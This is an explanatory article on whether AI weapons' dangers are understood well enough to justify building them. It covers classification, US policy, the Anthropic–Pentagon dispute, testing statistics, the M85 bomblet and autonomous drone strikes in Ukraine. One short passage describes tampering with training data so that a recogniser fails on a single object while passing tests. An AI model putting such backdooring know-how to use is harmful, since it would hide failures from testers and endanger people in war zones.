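# Are the dangers of AI weapons understood well enough to justify building them?

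## What AI weapons are and who is building them

AI weapons are weapons, or systems that direct weapons, in which machine learning helps to find, choose or attack targets. Machine learning means fitting software to examples. To teach a program to recognize tanks, for instance, engineers show it many pictures of tanks until it can pick out new ones, rather than writing rules for what a tank looks like. Some AI weapons are drones that steer themselves into a target after a person has chosen it, and others choose the target too. Others are programs used in headquarters to draw up lists of targets for officers.

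Some people argue that armed forces should wait to build AI weapons until engineers and commanders better understand how the weapons fail and how people could abuse them. Others argue that the dangers are already understood well enough, or that waiting is more dangerous than building them.

### Types of weapon and their disputed boundaries

A remotely piloted drone is an aircraft that a person flies over a radio or satellite link, and that person picks the target. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives into its target and explodes, nearly fit this definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators flew them for most of the flight and gave up control only for the final dive.

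A decision-support system proposes targets or plans to people, who then decide whether to attack. One example is Agent Network, a project in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January. (The Pentagon has used the name Department of War alongside Department of Defense since September 2025.) The project develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to help commanders with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

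An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives essentially the same definition, taken from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, seems to qualify. It is a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area for a target and then crashes into it. Its onboard sensors and software can reportedly find, choose and strike a target with no operator and no radio link. Ukrainian intelligence, which describes the V2U as autonomous, is an informed source but belongs to a party to the war.

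American policy defines two categories below full autonomy. With a supervised weapon, an operator can watch the attack and stop it ("human on the loop"). A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected ("human in the loop"). In practice, a weapon can fit more than one category.

AI weapons are hard to classify partly because a weapon may be able to do more than its owner allows. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company, can find and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm. Anduril markets them as supervised weapons, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on every attack. Just Security argues that a system's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. A change of orders could therefore move the same drone from one category to another,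 and an outsider could not tell from inspecting it which rule its owner followed.

It is also unclear what counts as selecting a target. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm against a specific tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is hard to say whether the operator or the software selected those targets. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, combined human and software targeting. Operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could keep flying after losing the radio link and use onboard software to identify and rank targets.

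Sometimes the facts are in dispute. A 2021 United Nations report described the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, being used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Its maker, STM, rejects that conclusion and says a human operator is meant to carry out every precision strike.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition also covers mundane systems that have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and attacks radar transmitters by itself, but it homes on a radio signal and does not need to have learned to recognise objects. Thirty years of experience with Harpy therefore provide some evidence about letting a machine attack unattended, but much less about whether a trained image recogniser can tell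 a soldier from a farmer. Some autonomous weapons are thus not AI weapons, and decision-support systems are AI weapons that are not autonomous.

### What "building" covers

Building a weapon takes several stages. Researchers develop the methods, engineers make a prototype, and testers measure how it behaves. A government then fields the weapon, which means giving it to forces for real use, and may also export it.

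An objection to one stage may not apply to the others. If nobody knows how often a weapon attacks the wrong target, that is a reason not to field it, but also a reason to test it, since testing is how anyone would find out. The concern that a working design will spread to people who should not have it applies to the prototype as much as to the finished weapon. American policy also separates the stages, providing for senior reviews before development and before fielding, although officials can waive some of them (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

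A country that exports an AI weapon may know quite well how it behaves when its own troops follow the instructions, but that knowledge may not cover what a buyer does with it. The Kargu-2 is an example, whichever account of what happened in Libya is right, because the maker's defence depends on how customers were supposed to use the drone.

The January strategy makes the stages harder to separate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department would judge success through "continuous field experimentation", giving operators AI tools and collecting their feedback within days. He told officials to remove "blockers" in testing and certification, and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into statute. He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A month leaves little time for separate trials of each model, and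 the advice to "test it but do not field it" is hard to follow where troops do much of the testing.

### Who is building them

Moving quickly on military AI is stated policy in the United States. The Department of War strategy describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and orders seven "pace-setting projects". Besides Agent Network, they include Swarm Forge, which pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find, test and scale up new ways of fighting with AI. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster.

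On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would buy drones and robotic weapons and direct their use. He argued that Ukraine shows the need for a system built to adapt, and that no single type of drone wins wars (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). As of early December 2026 the command is still a plan. A November 30 memo sets deadlines of January 7, 2027 for naming a nominee for commander and October 1, 2027 for an initial capability (obtained by Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

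The Pentagon has requested $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology in an attempt to triple spending on autonomous warfare, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). The figure overstates US spending on AI weapons because it is a budget request and includes defences against drones.

It is less clear how much autonomy American forces have already fielded. Just Security interprets current policy as authorising no offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report that the military has deployed one. The department has not directly confirmed this. Some projects could later produce such a weapon, including Project Whiplash, an effort to make autonomous armed jet skis.

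Ukraine and Russia are building AI weapons while at war, and jamming gives both a strong reason to. A remotely piloted drone is useless once the enemy cuts its radio link, but a drone that can finish the attack by itself still works. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the American directive argues in War on the Rocks that the war showed that such weapons are necessary for this reason. The V2U and the Spiderweb drones both date from the first half of 2025, and both armies adapt quickly, so they have probably changed their designs since.

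China's position is harder to state because there is no battlefield record of Chinese AI weapons comparable to the one from Ukraine. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, which is evidence of ambition but not of any particular weapon. Vocabulary is also a problem. American and Chinese specialists have met since 2019 in an unofficial dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, and they found that each side needed to write down what it meant by its terms. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* grew out of that finding. American arguments for speed rely on what rivals are doing, but the January strategy refers only to "adversaries" without naming any.

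### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, began quarrelling publicly over whether anyone understands these weapons well enough. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see what the department did with the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

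In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. Hegseth's January strategy then made the demand general policy, requiring "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services within 180 days. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are "not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He also conceded that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he called the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital to defending democracy. By his account, Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the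 models more reliable, but the department had not accepted. He objected only to fielding fully autonomous weapons now. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* similarly describes AI companies as generally thinking these weapons are not ready, rather than opposing them altogether.

Amodei's claim deserves some weight, since a developer sees failures of its own model that outsiders do not. But he gave no error rate or test result, so readers have to take his judgement on trust. His claim also concerns frontier models, and in April 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any such model inside an autonomous weapon. The software aboard a V2U is presumably much smaller and more specialised. Finally, Amodei was speaking of the models of February 2026, and by August the government was discussing using a newer Anthropic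 model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. OpenAI and xAI had by then accepted contracts for all lawful purposes. In its reply to Anthropic, the Pentagon did not claim that Claude was reliable enough. Officials did say they had no intention of taking humans out of targeting decisions, and Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, suggests that the two sides may have meant different things by "autonomous". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's side, contending that a military cannot plan with confidence around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That argument is about who should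 decide, so someone could accept it in full and still share Amodei's doubts about the technology.

After the refusal, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work. The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, and that the designation under one statute was arbitrary. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of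 War*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree. Neither court decided whether a frontier model can safely run a weapon.

### The argument for waiting

The case for holding back has a simple form:

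1. A weapon should be built only if its builders understand its dangers to some adequate standard.
2. Nobody understands the dangers of AI weapons to that standard.
3. So AI weapons should not be built, at least for now.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Amodei defends a narrow version of the argument, which applies only to deploying fully autonomous weapons that use frontier models. A campaigner who wants to stop research on every kind of AI weapon needs much stronger premises.

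Some critics reject the second premise and say that enough is known. For decades, militaries have used weapons that pick their own targets, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* warns against "phantom concerns" that come from misunderstanding the technology and how armed forces operate. The strength of this argument depends on whether experience with older systems carries over to software that has learned from examples, and the Harpy suggests that some of it will not.

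Other critics reject the first premise and say that full understanding is the wrong test. Hegseth argued in the January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what its makers intend. The jamming argument also treats delay as the greater risk, because a country whose piloted drones no longer work loses soldiers while it waits for better tests.

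The two replies are less independent than they look. Claiming that one risk outweighs another requires some knowledge of both, so a government that rejects the demand for full understanding still needs a rough idea of how badly its weapons could go wrong. Defenders of waiting, in turn, need to define "some adequate standard", which could mean almost anything. It could require proof that a weapon will never hit the wrong target, which no weapon in any arsenal could provide, or only a successful demonstration, which nearly all of them could. The right standard probably also depends on whether a weapon is being tested or deployed, since one strict enough to keep a drone away from the front may be far too strict for a prototype on a test range.

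## What it takes to know how dangerous a weapon is

A workable standard for understanding a weapon would state what its builders must know about it and how sure they must be. Engineers who certify aircraft, nuclear plants and ammunition have argued about both for decades. Most of their conclusions apply to AI weapons, though some features of these weapons make the problem harder.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

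In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot put numbers on the probabilities. An insurer who covers thousands of similar houses is dealing with risk, because it can estimate the chance of fire from past fires. A government wondering whether a rival will invade next year is dealing with uncertainty, because it has no such record. Andrew Stirling, a British scholar of science policy, later added ignorance, where people have not even thought of some of the outcomes.

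A single weapon can involve all three. Suppose an army buys a drone that uses a trained image recogniser to find tanks. On a test range, engineers can count how often it attacks a tractor instead, so the army knows that risk in those conditions. The army also knows that an enemy may disguise tanks as tractors, or the reverse, but not how often this will work. And the drone may fail in ways that nobody has imagined. Flying it over the same range another thousand times would give a more exact rate of attacks on tractors, but almost no information about disguises or unimagined failures.

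An army can predict some failures only in general terms. UNIDIR (2021), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, traces what it calls "known unknown" failures in autonomous systems to common problems with data. For example, an army can be fairly sure that a recognition system trained on patchy data will make mistakes, but it cannot list them in advance.

### How a weapon fails, how often, how badly, and whether anyone can stop it

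Knowing how dangerous a weapon is means knowing how it can fail, how often each failure happens, what the consequences are, and whether a person could notice the failure in time to stop it. People often know some of these things without the others. Engineers may know that low sun blinds a camera but not how often it will do so in a campaign. They may also know that a recogniser mislabels 2% of test images but not why.

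The harm an error causes depends as much on where the weapon is as on the error itself. The same misidentification could destroy an empty truck or kill a border patrol from a country that is not in the war. The time available to catch an error also varies widely. If a decision-support system puts the wrong building on a target list, an officer may have hours to spot the mistake. An operator watching a drone's final dive has seconds, and nobody can recall a drone that has no radio link.

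*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides up the reliability of general-purpose AI agents in a similar way. It scores 15 models on whether an agent repeats its results, copes with disturbances, predicts when it is likely to fail, and keeps the damage small when it does. Over 24 months of model releases, capability improved a lot but reliability improved only a little. The overall score leaves out severity because an average can hide rare disasters, as when an agent behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. The study didn't test weapons or deliberate attacks, so its scores are weak evidence about a drone under fire. They are still a reason to doubt that a rising success rate proves a system has become dependable.

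Predicting a system is also different from understanding it. *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study of military AI (Holland Michel, 2020), starts from the common view that an AI system should do what people expect and do it "for intelligible reasons". A system can meet either demand without the other. A pressure mine is easy to understand, since it explodes when something heavy enough presses on it, but nobody can predict who will step on it. A recognition system that has performed consistently for a long time may be easy to predict even though no engineer can explain its outputs.

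Understanding matters largely because it helps people see when a prediction will stop holding. Suppose image-recognition software has scored well on photographs of tanks, most of which show churned mud around the tracks. Engineers who discover that the software relies on the mud can foresee that it may fail on tarmac or snow, while engineers who know only the score won't find out until it is used there. Holland Michel asks what level of predictability and understanding is appropriate "in any given instance of use", which allows that a weapon may be understood well enough for one task but not for another.

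### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers run *n* trials of a weapon, and in each trial it attacks the wrong target with the same probability *p*, regardless of what happened in the other trials. The chance that all *n* trials go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

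Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. So 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 1%, and supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Each failure during a test increases the number of trials needed. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study of a cluster bomblet, calculates that supporting a claim of a failure rate below 1% takes 299 trials if none fails, 473 if one fails and 773 if three fail.

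A confidence level of 95% means that a weapon with a worse failure rate than claimed would do this well in testing less than one time in 20, not that the weapon has a 95% chance of being as good as claimed. To get the probability that a weapon is safe, testers have to combine the test record with what they believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did this for an observer who starts with no opinion about a program. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the program runs for another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for 1,000 more. An observer who claimed an even chance of a million hours after so short a test would essentially have had to believe it before testing began.

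Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take more than a million years to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

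Few people would demand that of a drone. Littlewood and Strigini noted that military systems often have looser safety requirements than civil ones, because simple, conservative designs may lose to a more sophisticated enemy. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is a more plausible target, but still demanding. It was the best figure that British nuclear guidelines of the time let anyone assume for safety-critical software.

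Carrying out 30,000 live attacks on a range would be slow and expensive, but running 30,000 images through an image recogniser might take an afternoon. Butler and Finelli allowed for tests that run faster than a system receives inputs in service. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing takes about 16 days, compared with a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second. They added that someone must also check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than running the test. For an image recogniser, that means collecting thousands of pictures in which people already know which objects are tanks, and the pictures have to resemble conditions in the war.

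### Why war breaks the assumptions

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the failure rate stays the same, the trials are independent, and the tests resemble real use. An enemy will try to make real use differ from the tests. If one scene in 10,000 fools a recogniser, a test on a random sample of scenes will show few failures, if any. But an enemy who learns what those scenes have in common can produce them on purpose, and the failure rate in battle could be closer to one in two.

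Conditions also change without anyone intending it. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested in and those it is used in. Littlewood and Strigini warned that test cases must be statistically representative of real inputs, and that engineers had no way to test software in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. If a bridge holds twice the expected weight, its builder can infer that ordinary traffic is safe. Software tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs, some of them ordinary, so it has no obvious equivalent of extra weight.

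Updates undermine a test record too. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nothing limits how much worse the new fault may be. They thought only a long failure-free run after the repair could restore confidence, so strictly, the count of trials restarts at zero. The Department of War has a 30-day target for adopting new commercial models. To support a claim that each model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the Pentagon's testing staff would have to run 1,000 trials a day, which would be a heavy load.

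Steady debugging does not remove the need for very long tests either. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command and control system whose engineers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, and the rest take longer and longer to find.

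Finally, many weapons may run the same model, so they may all err at once. Suppose the model errs in one scene in 10,000 and an army launches 1,000 drones at a time. If the drones erred independently, the army could expect about one error in every ten launches. If all 1,000 drones met the same scene, they would all err in one launch out of 10,000, and none would err in the rest. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but a commander who would accept an occasional error by one drone may not accept errors by 1,000 at once.

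Letting several different programs vote gives limited protection, because the programs can fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by the fact that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle. Image recognisers trained on similar pictures probably share hard cases too.

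### When the safety argument may be wrong

For rare disasters, builders usually cannot rely on a count of failures and have to argue that the disaster is unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observed that an expert who calculates such a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is:

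P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a manufacturer puts the chance that a drone attacks outside its assigned area at one in a million per mission, because a separate circuit disarms the warhead at the boundary. A reviewer sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that this reasoning is wrong, perhaps because jamming could distort the satellite positioning that the circuit uses. If it is wrong, the reviewer expects an attack outside the area on 1 mission in 100. The overall chance of such an attack is then 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million per mission, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possible mistake. The manufacturer would therefore gain much more by finding out whether jamming defeats the circuit than by refining the original calculation.

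Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite hospital studies that imply dose errors in 1–2% of drug administrations. These figures don't measure errors in weapons engineering, but they come from fields where people try hard to avoid mistakes.

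Ord and colleagues sort the possible mistakes into wrong theories, wrong models and wrong calculations. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. An American particle collider ran for five years while relying on a safety report with a flawed model. The report treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed the alternative. The corrected estimate of the danger was still tiny, so the mistake did no harm, but experts had missed it in a document about the possible destruction of the planet. The Manhattan Project's physicists faced the same kind of doubt when they calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

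The formula matters for claims that something almost never happens. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. When the stated probability is that small, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the study is wrong. The formula makes little difference when the stated risk is already high. It might move an estimate from 10% to 10.001%, and ordinary trials would reveal the fault in a drone that picks the wrong target one time in ten.

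One objection is that nobody knows the value of P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues agree that this is the hardest term to estimate, but reply that even a crude guess can change the answer a thousandfold. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since no one can prove that even dropping a pencil is harmless. They answer that when there is no plausible way for disaster to follow, *not* dropping the pencil looks just as dangerous, so the two risks cancel out. With AI weapons, disaster could plausibly follow from either building them or doing without them. A government that calculates almost no risk of defeat without them may also have made a mistake.

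The proposed remedy is a second safety argument that does not depend on the first. If the drone also carries a mechanical timer that makes the warhead safe after 20 minutes, jamming the satellite signal will not defeat both protections. The proposal also includes having one team assess the risk and another challenge the assessment.

### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

The M85, an Israeli bomblet weighing about 300 grams, shows how far a weapon's test record can differ from its behaviour in war. A typical artillery shell scatters 49 of them. A bomblet that fails to explode can kill whoever picks it up later, so the designers added a self-destruct device, meant to set off the charge if the impact fuze did not. According to Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines and unexploded bombs, producers presented test results with failure rates as low as 1%, which persuaded many countries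 to buy such bomblets.

British forces fired 102,802 M85s in Iraq in 2003, and their commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%, or about 760 duds. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there recalled finding two to four duds per shell, which implies a failure rate of 4% to 8%, but nobody had kept systematic records. King and colleagues got better evidence from southern Lebanon, where Israel used the M85 in 2006. They had a trained team search several strike sites, and at the three where they could establish a failure rate, it was at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%.

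These three sites do not give an average for the whole war, and King and colleagues do not claim that they do. Clearance teams learned of sites because people had found duds there, so strikes that left no duds would be missing. But the researchers also excluded shells that had failed to open properly, and including them would have raised the rates. They judged conditions in Lebanon favourable, with professional gunners, well-kept ammunition and mostly hard ground. The exact figure is uncertain, but their findings are hard to reconcile with a rate of 1%.

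A shortage of trials does not explain the gap. In 2006 the Norwegian military fired 9,408 M85s at a test range and counted 104 duds, or 1.11%. If the bomblets failed independently, the true rate in the same conditions was probably not much above 1.3%. But the range was flat, hard gravel, where the impact fuze nearly always worked. Only 35 of the self-destruct devices needed to operate, and 9 of those failed. On soft or overgrown ground, many more bomblets would have depended on the devices.

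The failure rate also depended on the gun. A stronger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, which can damage the bomblets inside. The Norwegian failure rate rose from 0.92% with the weaker charge to 1.47% with the stronger. Israel had guns that could fire a more powerful charge than any used in the test.

Engineers also misjudged the consequences of a failure. Some manufacturers and governments counted only armed duds as hazardous, which left about nine in ten of the Norwegian duds out of the figures. The Norwegian researchers expected to confirm that unarmed duds would not explode when disturbed, but when they put 93 unarmed M85s in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling, 18 detonated.

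AI weapons will not necessarily do ten times worse in war than in tests. King and colleagues think the gap is probably wider for bomblets than for other ammunition, because bomblets are light and easily upset by vegetation or soft soil. But the M85 was a small mechanical device that nobody was trying to deceive, and its makers did not revise it every month. When Lithuania withdrew from the treaty banning cluster munitions, it claimed that the technology had improved. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) disputes this and rejects any claim that a submunition can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. The charity supports the ban, but its objection to relying on range tests does not depend on that.

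### Ways to learn more than trials can show

Defenders of AI weapons can fairly reply that engineers never rely on trials alone, because they also know how similar machines have behaved and reuse designs that work. Littlewood and Strigini accept this kind of evidence but find it weaker for software than for bridges or engines. If a team has succeeded on all *n* previous projects and an observer starts with no opinion, the expected chance of success on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten leave about an 8% chance of failure, even if the next project closely resembles the others. A drone that recognises people does not closely resemble the Harpy, so the Harpy's record is weak evidence of how the drone will behave.

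Engineers can also make a system easier to check. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend keeping the number of interacting parts low enough that analysts can model how they fail. A learned recogniser with millions of internal settings is poorly suited to this approach, but the circuit that controls whether its output can fire a warhead can be very simple.

Simulation allows far more trials than a test range. A million simulated attacks without an error would support a failure rate below about 3 in a million inside the simulator. But if there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simulator omits something important, and in that case the weapon errs in 5% of attacks, the flawed-argument formula gives an overall failure rate of about 1 in 2,000. Another million runs would barely change that estimate. Comparing the simulator with live trials would help more, because a simulator that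 correctly predicts common failures deserves more trust about rare ones.

A third approach is to field a few weapons, watch them closely, and add more if they do well. This provides evidence from real conditions, which the M85's range tests lacked, and limits the damage if something goes wrong. But early failures harm soldiers and civilians, and the method works only if someone records those failures. Britain's use of the M85 in Iraq could have served as such a trial, since the duds could be counted, but the clearance work was too haphazard to yield a failure rate. Three years later the bomblet was used in a second war, with its reputation largely intact. The software must also stay the same long enough for the record to apply to it.

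Armies can reduce what a weapon has to handle by narrowing its use. A drone that may attack only ships, in a defined patch of open sea, for one hour, will meet far fewer kinds of scene than one over a town, so testers can cover a larger share of them. Littlewood and Strigini recommend a related approach of designing the software's surroundings so that it doesn't have to be extremely reliable, for instance by adding separate safety mechanisms. But narrowing a weapon's use makes it less useful. An enemy has no reason to stay in the patch of sea where the tests apply, and a commander under pressure may send the drone somewhere else.

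A moderate failure rate may also be good enough if the alternative is worse. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the danger to patients. If gun crews attack the wrong target in 1 engagement out of 100, about 300 representative trials without such an error would be fair evidence that a weapon does no worse, and 30,000 would be unnecessary. To make that comparison, an army would have to measure its own crews' errors. It would also have to account for the risk that weapons running one model could all make the same mistake at once, which human crews seldom do.

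## How AI weapons go wrong

An attack by an AI weapon has several steps, and each can fail in its own way. Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy military trucks on a stretch of road. The drone has to sense the scene, detect objects in it, classify them, choose one and attack it. Afterwards someone has to find out what it hit. Engineers understand fairly well how each step can fail, but armies have published very little about how often these failures happen.

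### The steps of an engagement

The drone's camera first captures an image of the road. Low sun, dust or fog can hide a truck or distort its outline, and later steps cannot recover what the camera failed to record.

The software then detects objects by marking the parts of the image that seem to contain them. OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025) describes such a system in use near Pokrovsk. The system draws green boxes around possible targets on the operator's screen and leaves the decision to the operator. A detector can miss a truck parked under trees or draw a box around a shadow.

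Classification gives each box a label, such as "military truck", and a low error rate here can still produce many wrong targets. Suppose the software correctly labels 95% of military trucks and mislabels 2% of civilian trucks as military. If 10 military trucks and 500 civilian trucks use a road, it will flag about 9.5 military trucks and 10 civilian ones, so slightly more than half of the trucks it flags will be civilian. On a road closed to civilians, the same software would flag no civilian trucks. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use for judging danger without a description of where the weapon will operate.

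The next step is choosing what to attack, if anything. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that the law of war requires human judgement about whether a target is lawful, whether the harm to civilians would be proportionate, and what precautions to take. A correct label settles only part of this, because a truck may be carrying wounded soldiers or standing beside a bus queue. A program that attacks whatever scores highest would not account for either.

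During the attack, the drone can switch to tracking a similar object near the truck, it can fly into a wall, or its warhead can fail to explode. The army can also misjudge the damage afterward. A drone with a video link sends pictures until impact, but without one the army has to rely on another drone or on soldiers who reach the site. If the army mistakes a wrecked decoy for a truck, the weapon's recorded hit rate goes up.

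Small failure rates add up. If each of the five steps from sensing to attack works 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole sequence works about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Most failures would only waste a drone, but in the dangerous ones the drone would continue its attack on the wrong object or crash among people.

### Unfamiliar conditions and false confidence

Recognition software can become much less accurate when conditions differ from those it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. In 2021 Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general, described an experimental targeting program that the service had believed to be about 90% accurate. With a different sensor and viewing angle, its accuracy was closer to 25%. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current weapons, but a military could easily overestimate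 a program's accuracy in the same way again.

The software's own confidence scores may give no warning that conditions have changed. Many classifiers produce a raw score *z* for each category and convert the scores into percentages with this formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The percentages always add up to 100, even if the object belongs to none of the categories. Suppose a classifier has only three categories, tank, truck and car, and a combine harvester gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The formula gives "tank" a score of 94%. Engineers can add a category for unknown objects, or check that about nine in ten objects with a 90% score are labeled correctly. But they make that check with the pictures they have, so the result may not hold when conditions change.

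Retraining can correct the problem once someone notices it. Before the 2026 reports of fully autonomous attacks, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that drones using machine learning still needed people to identify targets and to retrain the models for new or complex environments. Some drones now appear to identify targets without human help, but people probably still need to retrain the models, since software trained on summer fields will eventually be used in snow or in a ruined town.

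### Jamming, deception and tampering

An enemy can also cause failures on purpose, though jamming does not work against every drone. Some of Russia's Molniya drones, which are cheap fixed-wing aircraft, now have no radio link to jam and can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. Ukrainian crews shot one down over Zaporizhzhia for the first time in July 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026). Navigation by stored images may fail if snow, fire or bombing has changed the ground.

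Decoys and camouflage have long fooled human gunners, but a disguise that fools one drone's target-recognition model will usually fool every drone running the same model until someone retrains it.

Tampering is harder to detect. Someone with access to the training pictures or the code could make a recogniser fail on one object and work normally on everything else. Ordinary tests would probably miss the change, because the testers would have no reason to try that object.

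### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the south-eastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times investigated the strike and reported on August 24 that the drone, a Molniya, had selected its final target without a pilot.

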